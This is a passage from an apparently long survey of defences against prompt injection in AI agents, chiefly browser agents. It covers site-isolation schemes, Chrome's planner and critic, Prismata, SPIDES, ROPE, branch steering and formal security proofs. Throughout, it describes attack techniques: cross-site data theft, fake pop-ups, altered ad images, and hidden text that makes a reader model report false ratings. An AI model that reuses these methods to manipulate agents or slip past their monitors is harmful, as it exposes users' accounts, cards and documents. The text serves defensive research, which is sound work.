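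David C reached a similar conclusion in the same month, but for a more basic reason. A language model, unlike a database, has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so injection may "never be totally mitigated". He compares the model to what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its powers for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

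Both statements came out before Opus 5 and its zero in the browser tests. They are consistent with that result, since a rate can become very low without anyone being able to guarantee that it will stay there. Evidence from outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026 was mixed. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days, though this was shortly before the release of Opus 5. In August, the security organisation OWASP again put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications, although Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, describes the number of incidents as limited.

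The two organisations disagree more about what to do. OpenAI puts most of its effort into making the agent harder to fool. David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and points to CaMeL and to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns as examples. Anthropic is in between. It uses all the layers but recommends restricting the environment first, because protection inside the model will never be completely effective.

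David C suggests judging an agent by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to its tools. For the hotel errand, the worst case is whatever a stranger could do with the user's card, travel folder and email account. Limiting the card to €200 and denying the agent access to the passport scan might make the risk small enough to accept. If the risk is still too high, he advises, a language model may be the wrong tool.

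## The view that browser agents should be restricted site by site and by parts of a page

David C's advice to limit the worst case is hard to follow in a browser, where an agent can act on every site the user is logged into. Separating the reader from the actor is also harder there. An email tool has named fields for the recipient and the message, so software can check what a call will do. A browser agent mostly issues commands such as `click(101)`. The same command might book a room, reply to a guest's review or open an advertisement, and only the page shows which. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, call this the *web entanglement problem*. To work out what a click will do, a model has to read the page's structure, which contains text written by strangers.

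The model that chooses what to click has usually read the page too. A model can plan without seeing the screen, but this limits the tasks it can do. Some developers accept that the same model reads and acts, and instead limit which sites it may read or change, or which parts of a page it may see and use.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers already keep sites apart with a rule called the *same-origin policy*, which dates from 1995. It stops a script (a program that a web page runs in the visitor's browser) from reading pages that belong to another origin. An *origin* is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as http or https), host name, and port (a number that identifies a service on the host). Two pages on Hotel A's site normally share an origin, but the http and https versions of the same page have different origins.

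A script on Hotel C's page therefore can't read the user's webmail in another tab. The policy also separates a page from any *iframe* within it, a frame that displays a page from elsewhere. Many advertisements appear in iframes, and without the policy they could read the page around them.

People can copy text from one site to another, and an agent can do the same on their behalf. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) how this undoes the protection. The agent keeps a history of what it has read. If it sees a card number on one site and then follows an injected instruction on a second site, it may type the number there. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed between the sites. The same leak can happen without an attacker. If a user asks the agent to write a summary of a page in a text box on that page, the agent may include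 the contents of a frame from another site.

Wang and colleagues tested six models and five browsers with built-in AI agents. They found leaks between sites both with and without an attack. Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries those labels to whatever the agent writes. Before the agent enters text on a site with a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user. In the hotel errand, it would ask before the agent pasted the booking confirmation into a webmail page.

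SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero and made the browser 2% to 6% slower, with no significant loss of utility. The rate fell to zero partly because transfers that the user has approved no longer count as violations.

### Tests of existing browsers

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tests how seven agentic browsers handle the boundary between sites. The two University of Washington researchers ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, using their own web pages on separate domains. ChatGPT Atlas appears twice in the table because its Agent Mode gives the agent more powers.

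| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes, in auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | no | through chat memory | with permission |
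| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

The browsers in the first four rows can read another site's content in a frame and write it somewhere, which is what cross-site theft requires. On Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got a page to obtain the contents of a frame from another site, and a frame to obtain the contents of the page around it. The second attack is more serious because a malicious advertisement could carry it out on a site the user trusts. The first is less serious because sites with private data seldom let other sites show them in a frame.

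For Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the study shows only that the conditions for theft exist. All three refused to follow a simple instruction on a page, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try more sophisticated injections. The refusals came from the models, so the separation between sites was only as reliable as the models' training. The Atlas result is also limited, because in the basic obedience test the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined the report for not containing a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

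Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with access to all sites, can also run its own scripts inside any page or frame. An attacker who hijacked it could do whatever those scripts can do, although Anthropic blocks the agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, but the paper reports no fixes. After an April workshop, the University of Washington wrote that Perplexity had also declined the report, that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded, and that there was no clear way to remove the weaknesses while keeping the browsers' abilities. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be cautious on their project page, last updated that month, and in the paper they recommend avoiding such browsers for now. The products they tested were young. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) dates the launch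 of Chrome's auto browse to 28 January, so it was tested within days of its release.

The security company Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes successful attacks on several browsers, which it does not name because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. It traces the attacks to four kinds of unwanted data movement:

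- Outside text enters the agent's conversation.
- Private data from the user's sites enters the conversation.
- Data from the conversation changes the user's accounts or browsing history.
- Data from the conversation leaves in a request to an outside server.

The first alone can make an agent give false information. The first and last together leak the conversation, and adding the second lets an attacker steal from sites where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits was able to do this because the agents' requests automatically carried the user's *cookies*, small files that keep a person logged in.

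Its main proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. An agent that has read nothing from the web may send requests anywhere. After it has read one origin, it may contact only that origin, and after it has read two or more, it may contact none. This would stop the hotel errand almost at once, though Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible. After reading Hotel A's page, the agent could not open Hotel B's unless both were on the same booking site.

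### Chrome's exposed planner and isolated critic

Google has designed a looser set of limits for Chrome, which Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, sets out. For a task such as the hotel errand, the design works like this:

1. The *planner*, a Gemini model, proposes the sites it needs. A *gating function*, which never sees untrusted content, decides which of them are relevant to the task.
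2. The gating function sorts these sites into two lists. The agent may only read the sites on one list, and may also click and type on the sites on the other.
3. The planner reads pages from the permitted sites. Chrome hides any frame whose origin is on neither list.
4. The planner proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
5. A second Gemini model, the *User Alignment Critic*, compares a description of the action with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. After a veto the planner tries again, and after repeated vetoes it can return control to the user.
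6. Before a purchase, a message or another sensitive step, the agent tries to pause and ask the user for permission.

A version of the critic also checks the planner's requests to visit new sites. Ordinary code lets the planner write an address itself only if it is a known public one, since a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for injections.

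Parker says the critic was partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, but it reverses their division of work. In those designs, the isolated model decides what to do and the exposed model only answers questions. Chrome has the exposed model decide, then uses the isolated model to check its decisions. The agent can still react to what it finds on a page, but an injection reaches the model that proposes every action.

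Protection then depends on how well the critic judges each action. It should easily veto an email that sends the passport scan to a stranger, because nothing in the user's request calls for one. A booking at Hotel C is harder to catch, because it looks like the booking the user wanted and the critic isn't shown the ratings that make it wrong. Parker writes that web content can't poison the critic "directly", but a hijacked planner still chooses which actions the critic reviews, so it could keep proposing harmful ones that resemble the task.

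Google's first version was simpler than this design and kept only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini read frames from other sites, which is consistent with a missing read-only list, although the gating function might also have classified those frames as relevant to a request for a summary. They also note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance.

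*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again presented the critic and the site limits as central to Chrome's protection, but did not say whether the second list was in use. Neither Google post gives an attack success rate. Google still calls the agent experimental and tells users that they are responsible for what it does (*Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*).

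### Faults in the products and limits of the design

Much of what the two investigations found was poor or unfinished implementation. An agent doesn't need the user's cookies to read a public hotel page, and Trail of Bits recommends running such tools in a separate browser that has none. A browser can also withhold other sites' frames from the agent. Firefox sends its agent only the text of the outer page, though this also hides harmless frames, and its agent can't act on pages. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers ran on versions of Chromium, the open-source software underneath them, that were weeks or months behind on security patches. Chrome's missing list was also an implementation fault, since Google had already designed it.

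Even a perfect version of the site-by-site approach would not stop some attacks, because the attacker and the victim's data can be on the same site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary, the agent collected the names of contacts and parts of other messages, which could then be sent out through Instagram's own chat. The same-origin policy does not block this, because the data stays within one origin.

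Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard on 28 linked test websites they had built. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the output of any model that has read untrusted content. The figures therefore measure how many harmful actions SOPGuard's rule permits, and a well-trained model would obey far fewer injections.

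They also found that the policy forbids too much. Of their 56 ordinary tasks, 22 required the agent to move data from one site to another, as it does in the hotel errand when it emails the confirmation. Zverev and colleagues conclude that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users. A better boundary has to depend on who wrote each part of a page.

### Prismata: trust labels inside a page

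Prismata, which Villa and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in July 2026, is designed to draw that boundary without help from the site. It sits between the browser and an ordinary web agent. Before the agent sees a page, Prismata determines which parts to hide, which parts the agent can read but not act on, and which parts it can use.

It relies on web pages being trees of nested elements. A section might contain a list of reviews, which contains a single review. Every button has a *critical path*, the chain of elements from the top of the page down to it. The booking button on Hotel C's page might be in a form in the "Rooms" section, while the reviews are on another branch of the tree.

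Prismata makes three decisions, each with a language model that sees as little of the page as possible:

1. A *policy model* reads the user's task, and nothing from the page, and decides which kinds of content the task needs. Cancelling a subscription, for instance, shouldn't require advertisements or other users' posts.
2. The *action gate* looks at each button, link or form field with its critical path and decides whether the task calls for it. A hostile review can't influence the decision on the booking button, because the gate sees only that button's path.
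3. *Biba parsing* works down the tree one level at a time and labels each part as the work of the site's developer, a user, a seller or an outside party. It fixes the label of each element before it looks at what is inside.

The name refers to a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba, in which trusted processes may not read less trusted data and less trusted processes may not write to more trusted data. In Prismata, an element can never be more trusted than the element that contains it. If the parser marks a section as user content because of a heading such as "Reviews", everything inside the section gets the same label, and no text in a review can raise its trust level.

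For each element *e*, the action gate and the parser each set a level of permission, and Prismata uses the lower one:

permission(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), parser(*e*))

If the gate marks a "Reply" button as relevant but the parser has made the review section read-only, the agent can't press the button. Ordinary code enforces the result by removing hidden parts of the page from the agent's view and rejecting any click on a read-only element.

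An attacker can influence both decisions only if hostile text lies on the path to a button and no heading or other clue comes before it. Villa and colleagues looked for this arrangement on 5,664 real pages, using language models for the labelling. They found 90,408 paths with untrusted content. Something clickable lay below that content in 1,086 cases (1.2%), and in 94 of those (0.10% of the total) no clue came first. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and following them should change nothing on a well-built site, which left 15 risky cases. These shares describe typical pages and are not the chance that an attack succeeds, because an attacker who can find one of the rare weak spots would write there.

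The main test used GPT-5.4-mini as the agent on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of shopping, forum, programming and other sites. Villa and colleagues ran each condition three times.

| Condition | Utility, without → with Prismata | Attack success, without → with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% → 26.6% | – |
| "Shortcut" pop-up | 11.2% → 24.4% | 63.9% → 2.1% |
| "Fake Completion" pop-up | 2.3% → 24.8% | 92.5% → 0% |
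| "Ignore Instruction" pop-up | 0% → 19.9% | 100% → 0% |
| Average of the three attacks | 4.5% → 23.0% | 85.5% → 0.7% |

The fall from 85.5% to 0.7% is therefore an average over three versions of one attack, a pop-up that lures the agent into clicking. Pop-ups are a relatively easy test for Prismata because it can remove them as outside content without affecting most tasks. An injection in a review that the agent has to read would be a harder test. When nobody was attacking, Prismata made the agent fail about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

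The other tests are small. In the existing WASP benchmark, one of 21 attacks worked without Prismata and none worked with it, which is almost no evidence that Prismata helps. Adaptive versions of the three pop-ups succeeded between 65% and 100% of the time on 20 tasks without Prismata, and never with it. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate of each attack could still be as high as about 14%. Prismata raises the running cost moderately, from $1.11 to $1.62 in model calls for 20 tasks, if it reuses labels for pages with the same structure.

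Prismata works only on text, so it doesn't stop attacks through images. It also isn't designed to stop a fake review from changing which product the agent buys when the task requires reading reviews. Villa and colleagues regard that as a problem for the site's moderators.

### Labels from site operators and verified sources

Headings and layout are only clues to who wrote each part of a page, but the site's operator knows for certain. In Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, operators therefore mark each part as trusted or untrusted and list who may read it. Users list the sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted.

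From there, SPIDES works much like FIDES, which came from some of the same researchers. It hides untrusted or private text behind opaque variables. If the agent opens a variable that contains a guest's review, SPIDES must ask the user before the agent can click the booking button on a trusted site.

In the worst-case tests, no attack succeeded, and agents using five recent models completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks. The design blocks these attacks as long as the labels are right, and in these tests Zverev and colleagues had labelled every element themselves. Real operators would have to do this work on millions of sites. SPIDES also treats any unmarked part of a trusted site as trusted, so an operator who forgets to label the reviews exposes the agent to whatever they contain. Prismata, by contrast, works on today's sites but may guess wrongly.

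*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) looks for proof of origin that an attacker can't forge, such as an email service's verification of the sender, instead of trusting layout or a site's own labels. It lets a single agent read everything and checks the values the agent puts into sensitive fields.

Before the task begins, a language model called the *router* reads the user's request and sets a rule for each such field. For the hotel errand, it might require the hotel to be one of the three the user named and the recipient of the email to be the user. Ordinary code then compares every proposed value with the sources that the field's rule allows, which can include the request, a verified sender the user mentioned, and the user's records. If an injection on Hotel C's page causes the agent to try to send the passport scan to a stranger, ROPE blocks the email because the stranger's address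 appears in none of these sources. Rewording the injection can't change this result, because the check doesn't rely on a model reading the page.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE with four models on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often force the agent to change its plan. Attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, and adaptive attacks made almost no difference. The agent kept up to 84% of the utility it had without a defence. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for the unprotected agent, 15.0% for Kim and colleagues' system and none for CaMeL.

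ROPE's check rejects a correct value that the agent has calculated, such as a total price, if a field's rule requires the value to appear in an accepted source. It treats an unsigned web page as a single block that anyone may have written, so it can't accept the address a hotel gives on its page while rejecting one in a guest's review there. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE only with tools that have named fields. A browser command such as `click(101)` contains no recipient or amount to compare with the user's request, so a browser version would first need a trustworthy way to find out what the button does.

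## What false answers can do when injected commands cannot get through

Suppose the boundary between reader and actor works as intended, so that no command on Hotel C's page reaches the actor. The page can still make the reader return a rating of 8.2 instead of 7.6. The actor then books Hotel C, which is the wrong hotel, even though it took only steps that the user asked for.

The first real dispute between the design's supporters and critics is whether this counts as a failure. In the design's favour, the attacker gained very little. The program can only book one of the three hotels or none, and the passport scan stays in its folder. If a separate reader call handles each page, Hotel C's page can change only Hotel C's values, so the attacker can influence only whether the program books Hotel C.

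But the harm is small because this errand is low-stakes. If a plan pays an invoice into whatever account number the reading agent finds, a false number does as much damage as an injected command would.

### What opaque variables, fixed types and labels each do

An opaque variable carries a false value to the tool unchanged and also stops the actor from detecting that something looks wrong. An actor that could read Hotel C's page might detect the mismatch between its 8.2 rating and its many complaints.

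Fixed types limit the harm from false answers most when the plan treats many values the same way. The hotel program only checks whether a rating is at least 8, so a false rating either passes or fails that check, whereas a false account number can send the money to any account.

Labels can stop a document from going to a stranger's address, but they don't help with the rating, because the user wanted the choice of hotel to depend on the hotels' own sites.

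| What the deceived reader returns | Opaque variables | Fixed types | Labels with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command | The actor never reads it | The schema rejects it | The actor never reads it |
| An attacker's address for the passport scan | The scan goes to the attacker | The schema has no field for it, or passes it on as an opaque variable | The policy refuses or asks the user |
| A rating of 8.2 instead of 7.6 | The agent books Hotel C | The agent books Hotel C | The agent books Hotel C |

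The last row is the same in every column. The remaining defense is to limit the harm a wrong choice can do, for instance by setting a maximum price. Ordinary code should compare that maximum with the amount the booking service is about to charge, because a page that shows a false rating can also show a false price.

### Branch steering

The hotel program contains one test on a rating and one comparison of prices. Plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen depend on the reader far more often. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on CaMeL's design. The actor writes the whole plan before the reader looks at the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it can foresee. While the plan runs, a vision model serves as the reader and reports what is on the screen and where to click. The plans had about 40 branches on average, and about 24 of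 them depended on the reader's answers, compared with about two in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan, but can deceive the reading agent so that the plan follows a branch the attacker prefers. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Their agent has no labels or policies to stop it, because a click, unlike an email, has no recipient for a policy to check. Their results therefore show which attacks remain possible under separation when nothing else protects the data flow.

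They assumed an attacker who controls part of what the screen displays, such as an advertisement, but has no access to the actor. The attacker also knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. Assuming this knowledge favors the attacker, though perhaps only slightly, because browsing plans tend to begin with the same routine steps, and detailed planning instructions make them more alike.

Foerster and colleagues tried two attacks:

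- An advertisement imitates a routine notice that most plans dismiss before doing anything else. The reader reports it as the real notice, the agent clicks, and the browser opens a site the attacker controls.
- An altered image in an advertisement makes the reader choose the wrong link elsewhere on the page. On a site about medicines, the agent opened the page of one particular drug instead of the catalogue the user wanted, and the reader gave a plausible reason for the choice.

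There is no overall success rate for either attack without defences. The imitation worked every time against plans that handled notices in one common way. It failed against some plans that asked the reader for a specific kind of element, such as a button, because the simpler advertising format can't contain one. This modestly supports fixed types, since a narrower question allows fewer false answers. The image attack is a single demonstration against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download.

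They then tested two cross-checks, each of which stops the agent if it finds something suspicious. In *DOM Consistency*, another model compares the reader's answer with the DOM, the browser's internal description of the page's structure. In *Multi-Modal Consensus*, an independent model, usually from a different company, checks whether the answer fits the screenshot and the original instruction.

| Cross-check | Imitation attacks flagged | False alarms on ordinary tasks |
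|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The two checks faced different versions of the attack, so these numbers don't show which is better. DOM Consistency was tested on the easier version, which used the simpler advertising format. It fails on a richer format that lets the advertiser rewrite part of the page's structure. Ten runs is also a very small sample, and detecting six out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

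The figures are also ambiguous, because the paper's table presents them as detections while its discussion partly treats them as successful attacks. Either way, around half of the attacks got through.

The image attack got past both kinds of check, even when Foerster and colleagues had set them to favour security over useful work. A checker can catch an answer that doesn't fit the page, but this attack produced a false answer that fit it.

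False alarms are also a serious problem. Six of the seven false alarms were real notices that a checker mistook for fakes. In the Chrome browser, each check raised a false alarm on three of eight tasks, counting up to five attempts per task. Adding Multi-Modal Consensus also raised the cost of model calls for the 17 tasks from $5.40 to $18.37. A checker that looks for only one trick misses others, but broadening it to flag anything unusual stops more of the user's own tasks.

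How much harm the attacker can do depends on what the user's plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues go through the possibilities:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | What the attacker must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to a hostile site | A search for a common page element | One false answer |
| Make the task fail | A search for a common page element | One false answer |
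| Make the agent click a chosen item | A search for an element on the page | A false answer that survives any checks |
| Move money or submit a form | A step that pays or submits | At least two consistent false answers while the agent is logged in |
| Steal data | A step that reads it and a later one that sends it | False answers at both steps |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | – | Impossible |

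They consider it uncommon for a plan to both read and send data, but the hotel errand does both and also makes a payment. The easiest goal may also be more harmful than it looks, because if the next step in the plan is to type the guest's name and card number, an agent on the wrong site may type them there. Asking the reader which site is open gives weak protection, since the hostile page can influence that answer too. The browser has the page's real address, so ordinary code could check it before the agent types anything.

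### Measuring what an injection adds

False answers can also cause secrets to leak, and there are now proofs as well as tests for this kind of harm. The classical standard of secrecy is *noninterference*, which requires that nothing an outsider can see depends on the secret. Useful agents often violate this standard by design. For example, an assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone requesting a meeting reveals part of a private calendar, as the user intended.

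*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a standard that allows for this. It compares the agent with a *reference agent*, which runs the same plan under the same controls but has a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent is *relatively secure* if injections reveal only what the reference agent would also reveal. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send out the calendar, the attacker gains nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. The assistant fails the test if the instruction makes it add a password-reset code, which no ordinary request could have obtained.

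To make this exact, take two possible values of the user's private data, *s*₁ and *s*₂. A system leaks the pair if there is some content the attacker can send that produces visibly different results in the two cases. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair,

agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂) ⇒ reference agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂)

The calendar assistant passes because the attacker may send different content to the two agents, but this freedom also lets some bad cases pass. For example, an agent may be designed to tell a caller whether one guess at a four-digit code is right, and an injection may make it read out the whole code. The agent is still relatively secure, because for any two codes there is a guess that would have told them apart. Yet the injection reveals far more than one guess, which usually rules out only one of 10,000 codes. Dongol therefore also defines *uniform* relative security,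 which fixes the content sent to the reference agent before the secret is known. The code-checking agent does not meet this definition.

### The fence theorem

Dongol's most general result concerns an agent that isn't split at all. A trusted planner fixes the plan in advance, a model carries out steps such as summarising an email, and a *monitor*, which is ordinary software, allows or refuses every tool call. The *fence theorem* covers monitors that take tools away. If the monitor removes every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem under these conditions:

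- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injected program that could also overwrite the plan's values might put a secret into a message that the plan was going to send anyway.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It can't look at a secret, or at the monitor's replies, to decide when to obey.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses. The theorem compares only runs that send the same number of messages between reads.
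- The run comes to an end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must also be unable to go on obeying injections for ever.

The protection depends on when the agent gives up its email tool. If the agent reads a hostile email, then opens the passport file, and only then gives up the tool, an injected command can make it email the passport scan before the tool is gone. Giving up the tool just before opening the file isn't early enough either, because the agent may already hold other private data from an earlier session.

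On the hotel errand, the fence would take away the booking and email tools as soon as the agent opened Hotel A's page, so the agent could neither book a room nor send the confirmation. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs behind the same fence. A monitor that refuses every call trivially satisfies relative security, so someone has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

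A less drastic control is to have the user approve the exact call. If the user instead approves "the next email", an injected email containing private data can use up that approval, and the monitor then blocks the email the user wanted. If the approval covers only one exact message, nothing else can leave. An attacker who can see when that message arrives may still learn a little from the timing.

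Exact approval doesn't protect against false ratings, though. The request would show Hotel C at €120, which would look like a bargain to a user who hasn't seen the ratings.

### Separated agents that leak

In a separated agent, an injection can only change the reader's answers, so Dongol analyses this case with a different model of the attack. In the main example, Alice's agent reads her private notes and an email from the attacker. It gives both to the reader, asks it for a suitable reply, and sends that reply to the attacker. An honest reply would depend only on the email.

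| Separated agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No labels | Leaks |
| Labels, and the monitor refuses to send private values | Secure, whatever the reader does |
| The same, but the attacker sees which tool the monitor refused | Secure |
| The same, but the attacker sees refused requests with their arguments | Leaks |
| Labels, but the plan branches on the reader's answer | Leaks |

Without labels, the deceived reader copies the notes into its reply. It needs no tools to send them, because the plan already contains a step that sends whatever the reader writes.

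Labels stop the leak, but they also stop Alice's agent from answering anyone. The reader wrote its reply with her notes in its prompt, so even a completely honest reply inherits their private label, and the monitor refuses to send it. Even this protection fails if the attacker can see a refused request in full, for example in an error message, because the request contains the reply.

Much of the problem comes from putting the notes and the email into one question. In Dongol's model, the reader's answer can depend only on what the plan gives it, so if the plan gave it only the email, the notes could not affect the answer. That works for a simple reply, but not for an answer that has to draw on both.

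The branching case is harder to spot. The plan queries the reader and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. The actor wrote both numbers into the plan as constants, so they carry a public label and the monitor lets them through. But a deceived reader can base its answer on what the notes contain, and the attacker then learns one bit about them from the number. This is branch steering used to leak a secret. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to stop such leaks by also labelling values according to the conditions they depend on, but Dongol modelled only the normal mode.

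These verdicts are on small examples, each built to isolate one mechanism. The framework covers only leaks, not *hijacking*, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without revealing anything. An agent that books Hotel C because of a false rating can therefore still count as relatively secure. The analysis also leaves out multi-agent systems and agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because these have no fixed plan to give to a reference agent.

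### What labels can prove

CaMeL's designers argued for the security of their labels without proving it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, supply proofs for their own small programming language, the LLMbda calculus. Programs in this language can talk to a model, make a temporary copy of the conversation, clear it, and run code that the model writes. Every value and every conversation has a label. Once a hotel page enters a conversation, the conversation and any answer the model gives in it become untrusted. A programmer can create a reader by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and putting the page in it.

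The main theorem is a form of noninterference that covers every program in the language, including code that a model generates during the run. Secret inputs can't affect public results, and untrusted inputs can't affect trusted ones, except that both kinds of input may influence whether the program finishes. A program that a policy stops also counts as unfinished.

The theorem limits how much this exception can reveal. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of the various visible results for two different secrets, and let *d*ₚ and *d*_q be the chances that the program doesn't finish in each case. Then

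distance(*p*, *q*) ≤ (*d*ₚ + *d*_q) / 2

where the distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, the distance is at most 0.03. If it always finishes, the visible results have exactly the same probabilities.

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first is that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether that change happens, an unchanged variable keeps its public label even though it reveals something about the secret. The second gap is in the ordinary code outside the interpreter that retries a failed plan. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal that secret one bit at a time.

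However, labeling a rating does not make it true. Under the strictest rule, the hotel agent could never book a hotel based on an untrusted rating, so the language has a command, `endorse`, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues recommend it for values from a small fixed set, which limits how much information an attacker can pass through it.

A second theorem shows that endorsing a value in this way never weakens the protection of secrets. A false rating on Hotel C's page may win the hotel the booking, but the page can't use the endorsement to get the passport scan. A reviewer can also search the program for every `endorse` and consider what a false value would do there.

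They built an agent called Randori in this language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both with GPT-5.2. In the same study, attacks on CaMeL with its policies switched off succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attacked runs scored for security. The separation alone defeated nearly all of these attacks, so the benchmark gives little evidence about how much the labels add.

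The endorsements may help the agent finish more tasks. Without attacks, Randori with Qwen3.7-plus completed 36 of 48 runs when it could endorse values and 30 when it couldn't, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. The model writes the endorsements into its plan before it reads any outside data, so their safety depends partly on its judgement.

### Whether a person would have been fooled too

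One could object that people also believe false things on web pages. If Hotel C advertises a rating of 8.2, a human assistant may book it, and nobody would call that a security hole in the assistant. Jacob and colleagues come close to this view when they call deception arguably distinct from prompt injection, and Villa and colleagues leave fake reviews to the site's moderators. On this view, a defence against injection is sufficient once the agent is no easier to mislead than a careful person.

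The reply holds when the page makes its false claim openly. The hotel then has to show the inflated rating to everyone, including guests who know better and competitors who may complain. The agent can also take the precautions a person would, such as getting the rating from a booking site the hotel doesn't control or choosing a room with free cancellation. Having a second model read the same page wouldn't help, because it would find the same false number.

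It doesn't hold when the injection works on the reader itself. Hotel C's page can show every human visitor the true rating of 7.6 while hidden text makes the reader return 8.2. A person who looked at the page would not be deceived, and a guest who checked it later would see nothing wrong. Foerster and colleagues' attacks also work this way. They report that human observers could clearly see that the imitated notices were part of an advertisement, and the altered image seemed to contain only random specks. Against such attacks, the agent does worse than a careful person would.

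The comparison with human visitors is also less reassuring when many users rely on the same reader. People differ in what they believe, and some will notice a trick and warn others, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will work on most other copies. A hotel could win thousands of bookings this way, even if each traveller only ends up with a worse room.

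## How much work is lost when the acting model cannot see the page

The second dispute is about how many tasks a separated agent fails that an ordinary agent would complete. The loss varies widely. On AgentDojo, hiding every tool result cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. With typed return values, the calendar agent lost nothing, while the bug-fixing agent lost most of its repairs. The loss depends largely on how much the agent needs the page's content to choose its next step.

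### Three kinds of task

For some tasks, opaque variables are enough because the whole plan can be written from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to find this month's invoice and send it to the accounts department, the steps are the same whatever the invoice contains.

Other tasks depend on a small fact from the page. A user might say, "Book Hotel A if it has a room free on Friday, otherwise ask me." A schema can limit the reader's answer to yes or no, or the actor can write both branches into a CaMeL program before anything reads the page.

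In a third group, the instructions are on the page. The user might ask the agent to install a program by following the setup steps on its website, and the actor can't list those steps until something has read them. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of strict separation. A reading agent could summarise the instructions for the actor, but the summary could include steps an attacker had added. The safer options are to have a person check the instructions or to let a single agent follow them inside a sandbox.

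### Planning for a screen the actor never sees

Operating a computer through its screen looks like a poor fit for separation, because ordinary agents look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues built CaMeL-NOVA, the agent they used in their branch-steering tests, to find out how much of this work an actor could plan without looking. NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action". In one of their examples, the user wants the monthly weather forecast for Manchester:

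1. The actor receives the request and a list of functions, but no screenshot. It writes a complete program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. The browser might be closed, open on a blank page, or already showing a weather site.
2. To observe, the program asks a vision model to describe the screen, or takes the text of the page from the browser.
3. To verify, the program gives another model call that description and a condition the actor wrote beforehand, such as "a weather website is open". The answer is essentially yes or no, with a third option for cases that are unclear. The interpreter uses it to select a branch.
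4. To act, the program asks the vision model for the position of, say, the search box, and ordinary code clicks there and types. The code then checks whether the screen changed, so that the plan can try another approach if nothing happened.

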